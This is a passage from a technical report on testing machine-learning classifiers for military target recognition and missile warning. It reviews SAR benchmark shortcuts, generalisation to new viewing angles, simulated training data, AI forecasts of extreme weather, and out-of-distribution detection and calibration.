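The team tested the system on 5 square kilometres of ground, 177 ordinary targets and 162 targets under radar camouflage. The prescreener alone gave about 30 false alarms per square kilometre. The discriminator cut that to 3, and the classifier cut it further to 0.3. The complete system detected every ordinary target and 70% of the camouflaged ones.

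The team designed the system on those 177 targets and set its thresholds to find all of them, so the perfect score was not a test result. Only the 70% shows how the system performed on new targets. The false-alarm rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 0.3 per square kilometre over 5 square kilometres is only one or two false alarms. The prescreener discarded 18% of the camouflaged targets before they reached the classifier, which accounts for most of the misses.

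The system detected 70% of the camouflaged targets when the images combined three polarisation channels, each a different combination of the directions in which the radio waves vibrate when sent and received. With one channel and the same density of false alarms, it detected only 24%.

The Pentagon's MSTAR programme (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) then tried to test such changes systematically. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, list what it varied: the direction the vehicle faced, the radar's viewing angles, the position of moving parts, the equipment on the vehicle, how much of the vehicle was hidden, and differences between vehicles of the same type. They favoured systems that predict a target's appearance from a physical model, arguing that a system that matches against recorded examples can handle only the scenarios in its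 database. Their warning also applies to learned classifiers, which get their rules from recorded examples.

MSTAR also paid for regular evaluations by independent testers. After three years of these evaluations, Ross and Mossing (1999) wrote in *MSTAR evaluation methodology* that a better understanding of the testers' independence was one of the programme's main lessons.

The public part of the MSTAR data became the field's standard benchmark, but it is a much easier test than the programme had intended. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020) describe the usual setup in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*. A classifier trains on 3,671 images of ten vehicle types, taken at a depression angle (the radar's viewing angle below the horizontal) of 17 degrees. It is then tested on 3,203 images of the same types taken at 15 degrees. Only three of the ten types have images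 at 30 and 45 degrees, so the usual test of a large change in angle leaves out the other seven.

Several popular "extended" tests reuse the 15-degree images. Researchers add artificial noise, cover part of the vehicle or coarsen the resolution. This changes only one condition at a time, but leaves the vehicle in the same field. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended one, which makes published scores hard to compare. Every developer also has the test images in advance, so the tests lack the independence that Ross and Mossing valued.

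### Which recognition problems were solvable

In *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, a Lincoln Laboratory report, Dudgeon (1998) argues that automatic target recognition (ATR) includes many problems of very different difficulty, and so rejects the question of when "the ATR problem" will be solved. Engineers could already solve the problems in which they knew the target's appearance, the background had the same statistical properties throughout, and the target stood out from the background and covered enough of the image, usually 50 to 100 pixels. Simple matching against stored images worked well under those conditions.

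Performance fell when targets varied or when the background was patchy and full of other man-made objects. Dudgeon lists the turret, hatches, fuel drums, toolboxes, cables, shovels, cargo and canvas roof among the things that alter a military vehicle's radar image. Changing the radar's angle by a few degrees also rearranges the *speckle*, a grainy pattern formed when echoes from neighbouring surfaces interfere with one another.

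If a tank can face any of 360 directions, the radar can look down at any of four angles, and ten pieces of equipment can each be present or absent, there are 360 × 4 × 2¹⁰, or about 1.5 million, combinations for a single tank. Backgrounds vary even more, according to Dudgeon, and are harder to model. No collection of examples will cover all this variation. A larger test set does not fully solve the problem because, as Dudgeon points out, running a classifier over a great deal of data may give little insight into situations the data do not contain.

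Thirteen years later, Ratches was no more hopeful in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (2011), an Army Research Laboratory review that focuses mainly on infrared images. Ratches writes that an ROC curve is unique to its processor, scene, training set and test set. Any change in the target's condition or location, the background or the algorithm can change the result, which Ratches calls "the bane of the ATR technology". Ratches does not mention the sensor in this list, but the Lincoln Laboratory result with one polarisation channel is a good reason to add it.

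Ratches reports that recognition worked at a useful level against simple backgrounds, and better from the air than from the ground. It could cut the time a person needed to find a target by about a factor of ten. In cluttered scenes, however, it could produce so many false alarms that operators switched the system off. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because the detailed results are classified. Ratches also says that developers and government evaluators argued constantly over whether the test images represented real operations.

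Both reviews came before deep learning became the dominant method in the field. Deep networks now score about 99% on MSTAR in standard conditions. This could mean that the earlier difficulties came from older algorithms, depending on what the networks are recognising.

### Accuracy without the vehicle

A *shortcut* is a cue that separates the classes in the training data but does not belong to the object. If every picture of a tank shows wet grass and every picture of a truck shows dry grass, a classifier can score perfectly on those pictures by recognising whether the grass is wet or dry.

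MSTAR contains such a cue in the ground clutter that its training and test images share. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) traces warnings about this clutter back to Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005). They found that several automatic target recognition methods scored well by exploiting it, and they warned against extrapolating from MSTAR to real conditions. Researchers continued to use MSTAR as their main benchmark for another two decades.

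Researchers can look for a shortcut in three ways, which measure different things. One is to remove the vehicle from every image, then train and test a classifier on what is left. Any accuracy above chance means the background contains information about the class. In a 2018 study that Shaya cites, a network trained on background clutter alone reached more than 40% accuracy on ten vehicle types, where guessing would give 10%.

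Another method is to train on complete images and remove part of the image only during testing. Shaya cites work by Belloni and colleagues in which a network's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when the background clutter (grass) was removed, and to 27% when the vehicle was removed. The network apparently relied on the clutter almost as much as on the vehicle. But the training images included no vehicles on blank backgrounds, which may explain some of the loss.

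Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divided the credit for each decision among the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding clutter. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing the winnings of a team. Let *v* be the network's raw score for the correct vehicle type when only certain regions are visible and noise fills the rest. With *C* for clutter, *T* for target and *S* for shadow, the clutter's contribution is:

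φ(*C*) = ⅓[*v*(*C*) − *v*(nothing)] + ⅙[*v*(*CT*) − *v*(*T*)] + ⅙[*v*(*CS*) − *v*(*S*)] + ⅓[*v*(*CTS*) − *v*(*TS*)]

Each bracket is how much the score rises when the clutter is added to whatever is already visible. The weights average these rises over every order in which the three regions could appear.

Across eight networks, clutter received between 27% and 50% of the credit. Its share was highest in ConvNeXt-Tiny, where the vehicle itself received only 27%. ConvNeXt-Tiny also had the best test accuracy, at 98.2%, while the network with the lowest clutter share scored 97.2%. Choosing between these two networks by test accuracy would therefore have favored the one that depended more on clutter.

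Li and colleagues traced part of the cause to the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the background's. In MSTAR this ratio differs between vehicle types, and it differs in the same way in the training and test images. Although the scenes are all flat grassland, the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect the echo. When the researchers randomised the ratio, the clutter's share fell. The larger networks still used the clutter, presumably through its texture, which the change had left intact.

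### New scenes

MSTAR is old and small, and the shortcut might not appear in a better dataset. ATRNet-STAR, a recent public collection, has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, at four depression angles and in two frequency bands. Shaya tested both datasets with a modern network, ConvNeXt-Small, and averaged three training runs for every result.

For the "vehicle removed" condition, Shaya blanked out a fixed square around the vehicle. For the "surroundings removed" condition, Shaya blanked out everything outside a square. In each condition, Shaya trained and tested the network on the same kind of image. Chance accuracy is 10% on MSTAR and 2.5% on ATRNet-STAR.

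| Test | Full image | Vehicle removed | Surroundings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard conditions | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard conditions | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, other images from the training scenes | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% |

In the MSTAR test without vehicles, the network received only a 16-pixel-wide border of ground from each image, yet it identified the missing vehicle nearly three times in four. The newer dataset has the same weakness. Shaya also tested whether the position of the blank square alone could identify the vehicle, and accuracy was only 5.2%.

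The bottom two rows come from the dataset's official scene-change test. The network learned from vehicles on sandstone and bare soil and then had to recognise them at a factory, in a city and in woodland. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. Removing the surroundings raised it to 30.8%, so the background was misleading the network in new scenes. Other networks do about as badly, with the dataset's own published results for this test ranging from 12.9% to 33.6%.

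The background explains only part of the collapse. Removing the surroundings recovered 8 of the 74 percentage points lost, but accuracy still fell from 94.7% to 30.8% with only the square around the vehicle left in the image. Part of the reason is that the square measures 80 pixels on each side, while the typical vehicle fits in a box of 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of the "vehicle" image is still ground and shadow. The vehicle's own echo also interacts with whatever stands near it.

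The test is also harsher than a simple change of scene. The bare-soil images cover only 11 of the 40 vehicle types, so the network saw the other 29 in only one place. The starting point of 96.8% is probably too high, because the official standard test of ATRNet-STAR splits its images at random. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and that a random split puts them in both the training and test sets. A network that has seen a car on one patch of ground may then classify it from a slightly different direction just by recognising the patch. A fair baseline would be lower, which would make the fall smaller but still very large.

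Training on more radar images may not make a network pay more attention to the vehicle. SARATR-X is a *foundation model*, a network that learns general features from a large collection of images before developers adapt it to a task. It learned from about 180,000 SAR images by filling in hidden parts. On full images in standard conditions, it did about as well as ConvNeXt. With the vehicle removed, it did better than ConvNeXt by 5.9 points on MSTAR and 4.2 on ATRNet-STAR. In new scenes, its accuracy was 16.8%, or 26.1% with the surroundings removed.

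Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background, but the experiment shows only that it can extract more information from the background when it has nothing else to learn from. The method of Li and colleagues could measure how much it uses the background when the vehicle is visible. The ranking in new scenes is also unsettled, since SARATR-X is slightly ahead of ConvNeXt in the dataset's official results. But in both sets of results, the extra training on radar images did not solve the problem.

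### New angles and gaps in the library

Shaya's other experiments vary the viewing angle. The networks trained on images from one, two or three of the four depression angles in ATRNet-STAR (15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees), always with 230 images of each vehicle, and were tested on the remaining angles. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on other images from that angle.

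These averages cover a wide range. A network trained at 30 degrees scored 71% at 45, while one trained at 45 scored only 42% at 60, although the gap was 15 degrees in both cases. So testers cannot assume that a 15-degree gap lowers the score by a fixed number of points, even for this one dataset.

With the number of images fixed, extra training angles helped only if they were closer to the test angle. A network trained only at 15 degrees had 22% accuracy at 60 degrees, and replacing some of its training images with images from 45 degrees raised that to 39%. But for a network trained at 30 degrees, replacing some images with less useful ones from 15 degrees lowered accuracy at 45 degrees from 71% to 64%. Shaya did not test whether extra angles would help if they came with extra data.

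A real system would have images of most targets at most angles. To imitate this, Shaya gave the network images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle and withheld those of the other ten.

| Training angle and test angle | Accuracy when no type has images at the test angle | The ten missing types, when the other 30 have images | The 30 types with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° and 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
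| 15° and 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 15° and 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

The network did worse on the ten missing types with a nearly complete library than with one that had no images at that angle. In the last row, it misidentified 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 other types. Shaya attributes this to the network learning to associate the look of the new angle with the types it has seen there. An evaluator who averaged the results over all 40 types would see a decent score and might never notice the poor results on these ten.

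The same situation arises in missile warning, where the library will usually describe older missiles and research rockets well when a new one appears. Shaya calls the errors "confident", but the experiment counted the names the network gave, not its confidence scores. The network also had no option to answer "unknown", so the experiment did not test whether such an option would have caught these errors.

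Shaya suggests referring a case to an analyst when the viewing angle is far from that of the nearest library image of each candidate type. The system can calculate this gap easily because it always knows its viewing angle. The evidence for all these results is limited. It comes from one main network and one foundation model, covers angles only in 15-degree steps, and uses radar brightness without the other information a SAR signal carries. The direction of the results agrees with two decades of earlier work on MSTAR, but the exact percentages should not be applied to any other system.

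### Reports from the field

Evidence from systems in use is much more limited. In 2021, a US Air Force targeting tool that its users believed was about 90% accurate was reportedly right only about 25% of the time. In 2024, there were reports that Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets in surveillance images with AI, lost accuracy in snow. Both are press accounts rather than published tests. They are consistent with the laboratory results, but evaluators can't take an error rate from them to use elsewhere.

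*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence for the claim that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The monitoring group Airwars also published the investigation, as *Maven's dawn*. Civilian deaths depend on who orders strikes, where and under what rules, so an increase does not show that the software misidentified anything. The investigation does suggest that years of operations have not produced public evidence of better accuracy.

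### From parked vehicles to missile plumes

A radar image of a parked truck and an infrared signal from a rising missile have little in common physically, so some of the problems in ATR should not affect missile warning. SAR sends out radio waves and records the echoes, which produces speckle and radar shadows. An infrared satellite only receives radiation, so its data have neither. ATR must also handle changes to a vehicle, such as a turned turret or a removed toolbox, and missiles have no such parts.

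The recognition task is different too. Dudgeon's solvable cases needed 50 to 100 pixels on the target. From tens of thousands of kilometres away, a plume is close to a single point of light, so a classifier has to work from its brightness, how the brightness changes, and how the point moves. Similar missiles are therefore harder to tell apart by appearance, but a launch is easier to notice because a burning motor is bright and soon moves fast. Ratches lists detecting movement and change among the methods that have had some success. Telling a launch from a harmless heat source is also simpler than identifying a vehicle as one of 40 cars, buses and trucks. Shaya's 22.8% therefore can't be used to estimate how well a plume classifier would perform in sky conditions it was not trained on.

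Infrared is worse than SAR in other respects, because the infrared background changes with the sun, while a SAR sensor supplies its own illumination. Ratches notes that the same vehicle can look different in infrared between day and night, between seasons, and after rain. In missile warning, sunlight on clouds probably caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

Shortcuts are probably the most important problem the two fields share, because they come from how people collect data and not from the physics of the sensor. In peacetime, long-range missiles fly mainly in tests from a few ranges. If most long-range launches in a training set come from those ranges, a classifier can learn to rely on the terrain around the range, the usual hour of a test, or the angle from which one particular satellite views the site. It would score very well on more launches from the same ranges. In a war, the missiles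 would come from silo fields, mobile launchers and submarines, where those cues are absent or misleading. Shorter-range missiles are less of a problem because recent wars have supplied data on launches from many places.

The radar results show that a high score on familiar data cannot rule out such a weakness, and that a few extra training runs can reveal it. They do not show whether any existing plume classifier has it. For the Space Force's clutter filter, the main question is whether any of the 100,000 recorded tracks in its trial came from a satellite, region or season missing from its training data.

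### A short test procedure

These steps adapt ATR testing practice to a plume classifier. Most need only archived data and people who did not build the classifier.

1. **List the conditions.** Developers record the sensors, targets and surroundings in the training data. Operators list the conditions they expect in use. Whatever appears only on the operators' list is an extended condition and needs a test.
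2. **Hold out whole groups.** Testers set aside every track from one satellite, one launch region or one season, instead of a random tenth of all tracks. Everything recorded from a single launch stays on the same side of the split, because a second view of it is nearly a duplicate.
3. **Change one condition at a time.** Starting from a standard case, testers change only the satellite, then only the season, and so on. This shows which changes matter. If six conditions can each take three values, it requires 13 tests, including the standard case.
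4. **Then change several together.** Testing every combination of those six conditions would take 729 tests, but testing every pair adds only 60 to the 13. Known hazards that involve three or more conditions, such as the 1983 alignment of sun, cloud and satellite, deserve tests of their own.
5. **Look for shortcuts.** Developers train one version of the classifier with the hot spot removed from the images and another with only the hot spot left, and report both scores with the size of the region they removed. For a classifier that works on tracks, they can train a version that receives only the place, the hour and the name of the satellite. If that version can pick out the launches, so can the real one, without learning anything about missiles.
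6. **Report each condition separately.** An average would hide a failure like that of the ten missing vehicle types. Testers give the detection and false-alarm probabilities for every held-out group, at a threshold chosen before they open the held-out data. Adjusting it afterwards would make the results look better than anything operators could achieve, since they will have no labelled examples of a new condition when it first occurs.

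## Preparing for events with few or no real examples

Testers can hold out data from a satellite, season or launch region only if they have recordings from it. Nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack or can stage one. Firing hundreds of long-range missiles as an experiment would use up much of a country's arsenal and make other countries think a war had begun. Even a recording of a real attack would show only one attacker following one plan. Developers therefore have to train and test on events that resemble an attack only in some ways.

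### What can stand in for an attack

| Substitute | What it shares with a large attack | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Test launches of long-range missiles | Real missiles and motors, recorded by the real sensors | Hundreds of launches at once, wartime launch sites, missiles nobody has tested yet, damaged sensors, jamming |
| Space launches | Large multi-stage rockets with bright plumes | A path towards a target, simultaneous launches, an opponent |
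| Theatre missiles in recent wars | Hostile launches in large numbers, from many places | Intercontinental missiles, attacks on the warning satellites |
| Simulation | Whatever the designers include, such as new missiles, jamming or a failing satellite | Whatever the designers leave out or get wrong |

A test launch is the closest match for a single missile, but militaries usually test one or a few at a time. The Soviet exercise that alarmed American officers in March 1980 involved four missiles. Such small launches are a poor guide to hundreds of plumes rising within minutes of one another, some close enough to blur together in the image.

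Space launches are most useful as examples of harmless launches. Some space rockets use motors from retired ICBMs, so a classifier may have to distinguish them from missiles by flight path instead of by plume. Because there are few well-known launch pads, a classifier could also learn to identify space launches by location, as it could with missile launches from test ranges.

Most missiles fired in recent wars have smaller motors than an ICBM and burn for a shorter time, so their plumes follow a different curve of brightness over time.

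Recordings of damaged sensors are rare, but testers can imitate some damage by deleting one satellite's data from a recorded launch or by adding noise. They need simulation for other kinds of damage.

### Learning from very unequal classes

The Space Force's tracks include about 1,200 false events for every real one. A program that called every track false would be right 99.9% of the time and would miss every launch. Training reduces the average error over all examples, so a classifier can achieve most of that reduction by giving nearly every example a low score.

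For an ideal classifier, the score *s* follows from the mix of the training data:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = (number of launches / number of harmless tracks) × *L*

Here *L* is how many times more likely a launch is to produce the signal than a harmless source is. With one launch for every 1,200 harmless tracks, a signal with *L* = 100 gets a score of 0.077, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject it.

The usual remedy is *reweighting*, which multiplies the penalty for errors on the rare class. A weight of 1,200 on launches multiplies the right-hand side by 1,200, so the same signal now scores 0.99. Copying every launch 1,200 times has the same effect. But reweighting doesn't change the order of the tracks, so lowering the original classifier's threshold to 1/1,201 would have flagged the same ones. The new score also overstates the probability that this track is a launch, which is still about 8% if operators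 see the same mix of tracks.

Reweighting can help imperfect classifiers fit the few launches in their training data better. It can also lead them to memorise those launches, including accidental details such as a nearby cloud. It does nothing for a missile type that has no examples to weight.

Developers can also add synthetic examples. Blending two recorded launches produces an intermediate example, which may fill a gap in the data but cannot reveal a signature outside the recorded range. Generative networks, which learn to produce new images from examples, have a similar limit. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) reviews work in which such networks made simulated radar images more realistic and raised accuracy to almost 95%. However, the method needed real measurements and failed on vehicle types missing from them.

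A physics simulator can produce a signature that nobody has recorded, but it relies on engineers' estimates of the missile's motor, fuel and flight path. If an estimate is wrong, every launch simulated from it will contain the same error, however many are run.

### Simulated images against measured ones

Simulation can give a good estimate of a classifier's detection rate but a bad estimate of its false-alarm rate. Ratches reports that a target recogniser had "quite comparable" detection probabilities on real and simulated images but a "much different" false-alarm rate. Ratches suspects that the simulated backgrounds contained different confusing objects from the real ones, and that the simulated sensor noise was unrealistic.

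A simulation of the sky could have the same fault. Engineers may model a motor well but leave out the odd reflections, fires and sensor glitches that cause false alarms. That omission would make an alarm look far more believable than it is.

The most direct evidence on training comes from SAMPLE, a public dataset that pairs measured MSTAR images of ten vehicle types with simulated images of the same vehicles at the same angles. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* calls the remaining difference between the paired images the "synthetic/measurement gap".

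In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 806 of the simulated images. At first the networks identified only 11% to 26% of a set of measured images, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers then added heavy random noise to the training images, and accuracy rose to between 73% and 92%. They presume that the noise made the networks less sensitive to the background and to individual pixels.

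The table gives the accuracy of 50 networks trained with this noise. The networks had the same design and training images but different random starting values.

| Test images | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, elevation 14–17° | 72.9% | 94.4% | 99.6% |
| Measured, elevation 14–17° | 69.9% | 78.9% | 86.5% |
| Measured, elevation 30°, two vehicle types | 10.5% | 53.9% | 95.6% |

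The top row overstates test performance because it includes the training images without their noise. The bottom row covers only 114 images, but every network was tested on the same 114, so the very wide spread comes from differences between the networks, and a developer who trained only one could have reported almost any result.

The noise level is a greater problem for missile warning because developers preparing for an unseen missile have no measured images on which to test noise levels. The researchers found the best value by trying several on measured images, and it was much higher than the value an earlier team had found for other networks. Kreucher, in *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*, tested more than thirty network designs on SAMPLE, training each 100 times, and found that accuracy on measured images also depended strongly on how the developer scaled pixel brightness.

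SAMPLE is also an unusually easy case, because its developers matched the simulation closely to the actual vehicles. Camus and colleagues report that methods with almost 95% accuracy on SAMPLE dropped to 66% under slightly less favourable conditions. Their own experiment was closer to what a military would face with a foreign vehicle. They ran 3D models from the internet through two simulators, without adjusting the models to fit the measured vehicles. One simulator searches for the simple shapes that dominate a radar echo, and the other traces rays as they bounce. Classifiers trained on both sets of images identified almost 88% of the measured MSTAR images.

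The surroundings also need to vary. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, simulated the vehicles on 30 different ground surfaces, because radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground. Leaving this variation out of the training data could reduce accuracy on measured images by more than 4%. With all 30 surfaces, accuracy was 87%.

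Networks trained on measured MSTAR images score about 99%, but they can use the background shortcut in those images. A classifier trained on simulated vehicles with random backgrounds cannot learn that shortcut, so training on simulated images may reduce accuracy by less than the 11-point gap suggests. None of these experiments measured false alarms, because every SAMPLE and MSTAR test image contained a vehicle.

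### Forecasting storms stronger than any in the training data

Researchers can test a weather model by leaving the strongest storms out of its training data and then comparing its forecasts with what happened in those storms. Such storms are rare, but enough occur to make this test possible, whereas missile warning has too few real events for it.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the global weather six hours ahead and repeats the step to look further. They trained it on five versions of the weather record from 1979 to 2015:

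- the full record;
- the record without any sample that contained a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or stronger, which removed a quarter of the data;
- the record with as many other samples removed at random, but with all the strong cyclones kept;
- the record without strong cyclones in the western Pacific;
- the record without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

The researchers measured storm strength by central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. They removed samples with tropical pressures below 988 hectopascals (hPa) from the training data and tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5 on the 1-to-5 scale. They trained five networks on each version of the data and ran each network from 51 slightly different starting conditions, so each version produced 255 forecasts of a storm from any one starting time.

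The networks trained on the full record forecast strong cyclones fairly well, though somewhat too weak, and removing training data at random made little difference. When strong cyclones were removed from the training data, the forecast pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If a storm had already passed the 988 hPa limit when the forecast began, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all forecasts from these networks stayed above 980 hPa for five days, whereas almost all forecasts from the networks trained on the full or randomly reduced record went below 970 hPa. The public would have been warned of a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, with no sign that the forecast was wrong.

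Ordinary tests would have missed this failure, because the networks trained without strong cyclones did as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest cyclones.

The results were better when the networks had been trained on strong cyclones from another ocean. The version trained without strong western Pacific storms forecast 3 of the 13 Category 5 storms there about as well as the full version did. The training data for every version also included many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water, so winds and pressures are related differently in the two types.

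A later study of Dubai's record rainfall in April 2024, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. The area received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the maximum in the training data for that region was 33 mm. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast the storm accurately up to eight days ahead, but a third underestimated the rain. The training data contained similar storms in other regions with as much rain or more, and experiments suggested that the models had learned from those. The researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms.

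### Better results from newer weather models

Researchers disagree about how badly AI models handle unprecedented weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested several AI models on local heat, cold and wind records from 2018 and 2020. A leading physics-based model did better on all three. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. The models also tended to make errors on the same events, so agreement between them would have been weak evidence that a forecast was right.

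But these models give a single forecast, close to the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 42°C and a 90% chance of 36°C. A model that forecasts the average, 36.6°C, will be 5.4 degrees too low whenever the temperature reaches 42°C, even if it weights the two outcomes correctly. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested four newer AI models that produce many forecasts and so give a probability, *p*, that a record will fall. One of its measures was the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it does not. The study averaged the score over all cases, so missed records and false alarms both made it worse.

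The AI models beat the leading physics-based system on heat and cold records at almost every lead time, including records broken by wide margins. For wind records, their advantage shrank as the record-breaking margin grew. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found the same for heat and confirmed it with weather station measurements.

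The choice of test cases explains part of the disagreement. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), the physics-based model forecasts record-breaking events much more often than single-forecast AI models, so it has an advantage when researchers score only the cases where a record was actually broken. AI models generally do better when false alarms are worse than misses. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the problem and also selected cases by what was forecast instead of what happened, and the physics-based model still did better. However, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that rankings for 2020 could reverse when they changed only the dataset they treated as the truth.

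AI also has a good record in live hurricane forecasting. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that has run live since June 2025 and is used by the US National Hurricane Center. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its five-day position forecasts were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based system. It also predicted wind strength better than a specialised regional model. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that another recent model, FGN, located about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than the physics-based system, but underestimated their peak winds.

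Alet and colleagues say their results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extreme events. The results show that it can do very well with enough examples, since the DeepMind model trained on a database of nearly 5,000 cyclones. None of these studies retrained a probabilistic model without any of the strongest storms, so we don't know whether one would pass the test that FourCastNet failed. A local heat record is also an easier case, because the same temperature may be common elsewhere in the training data.

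A familiar missile rising from an unfamiliar silo field is like a strong cyclone in a new ocean, and a classifier may well recognise it. A missile with a new kind of motor is more like the storms that were missing from FourCastNet's training data for every ocean. The comparison is loose because a forecast must get a storm's strength right, while a classifier only has to put a launch on the correct side of a threshold. An unusually bright plume might be easier to detect than an ordinary one, but an unusually dim or brief one could get a low score, again with nothing to indicate that the score was wrong.

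### Building a rare-event test set

As with the held-out recordings, developers should not see this test set until the classifier and its threshold are final.

1. Start with recorded launches and vary them within the limits of physics. Testers can change the burn time, brightness, viewing angle and cloud, combine many launches into one scene, or remove a satellite. They can also search for small changes with serious effects. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, slightly altered the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the simulation it followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Missile engineers would need to reject any variant that no rocket could fly.

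2. Place simulated plumes in recorded backgrounds, and estimate peacetime false alarms from real harmless events only. This avoids the weakness that Ratches describes. A wartime background, with fires and nuclear explosions, still has to come from simulation, so testers should report those false alarms separately.

3. Withhold missile types. Developers retrain the classifier without one type, then without its whole family, and finally with the same number of other launches removed at random. The last version shows whether a drop comes from the missing type or just from having less data. Testers report the result for each withheld type separately.

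4. Use independent simulators. Developers train on one and testers use another, from a different team with its own estimates of the missile. The two radar simulators that Camus and colleagues used came from one company and shared the same 3D models, so a wrong model would have affected both. Testers should compare each simulator with recorded test launches before they rely on it for missiles nobody has recorded.

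5. Keep a list of what no test covers. It might include a motor that nobody has observed, more simultaneous launches than the simulator can handle, or a form of jamming that engineers cannot model. Each entry names the closest test and how it differs from the real condition. Where no test comes close, the space for the detection probability stays blank.

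## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to classify

A warning system will encounter some events that no test set covered. A classifier could still be safe to use if it detected that such an input was unlike its training data and declined to classify it. Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes *open-set recognition* as the combined task of naming known categories correctly and rejecting unknown ones. Shaya's network had no way to reject an image, so it gave familiar names to vehicle types missing from its library.

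### Why a classifier can be confident about something new

A classifier with several categories first computes one number for each, called a *logit*. The softmax function then turns the logits *f* into scores that add up to 1:

score for category *k* = exp(*f*ₖ) / Σ exp(*f*꜀)

The sum runs over all categories *c*. In this invented example, the classifier knows three heat sources.

| Input | Logits for missile, space launch, wildfire | Softmax scores |
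|---|---|---|
| A typical missile | 6, 3, 0 | 0.950, 0.047, 0.002 |
| An unknown object | −6, −9, −12 | 0.950, 0.047, 0.002 |

The unknown object matches all three categories badly, but it gets the same scores as the missile because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The scores must add up to 1, and "none of these" is not an option. Developers could add a fourth category for everything else, but they would need examples of everything else to train it.

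A classifier can also be confident when it extrapolates beyond its training data. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a top softmax score of 0.67. If an object is so bright that all three logits double, the top score rises to 0.87, even though the object is less like anything in the training data.

### Calibration

A classifier is *calibrated* if its scores match how often launches occur, so that 90% of events scored 0.9 are launches. To check this, testers group events by score, compare the average score in each group with the actual share of launches, and average the gaps. A common correction is *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by the same number *T* before the softmax. A *T* above 1 makes the scores less extreme without changing which category scores highest. Developers choose *T* using labelled data, so the correction suits the conditions in which they collected the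 data.

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the threat is real. If a new cloud pattern makes harmless sources produce the same signal five times as often, the odds fall to 9 to 5, a probability of about 64%, but the classifier still outputs 0.9.

Rainey and colleagues found a similar effect with radar images of vehicles, using a detector that accepted or flagged each image. On new simulated images prepared like the training data, four networks correctly identified 94% to 96% of the images that the detector accepted. On measured images, they correctly identified only 76% to 92% of those accepted. A user who relied on the first result would expect an error rate of about 5% on the accepted measured images, but the actual rate was 8% to 24%.

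### Ways to measure unfamiliarity

Most detectors give each input a familiarity score and flag inputs that score below a threshold. The simplest uses the *maximum softmax probability*, the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. This works only if unfamiliar inputs get low probabilities, so it fails in the example above, where both inputs get 0.950.

The *energy score* also uses the size of the logits:

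*E* = *T* log Σ exp(*f*꜀/*T*)

With *T* = 1, the missile gets 6.05 and the unknown object gets −5.95, so a threshold of 0 would separate them. But real unknown objects do not always have low logits. In ordinary training, the error depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all of them leaves it unchanged. Training therefore does not force the logits to be low for unfamiliar inputs.

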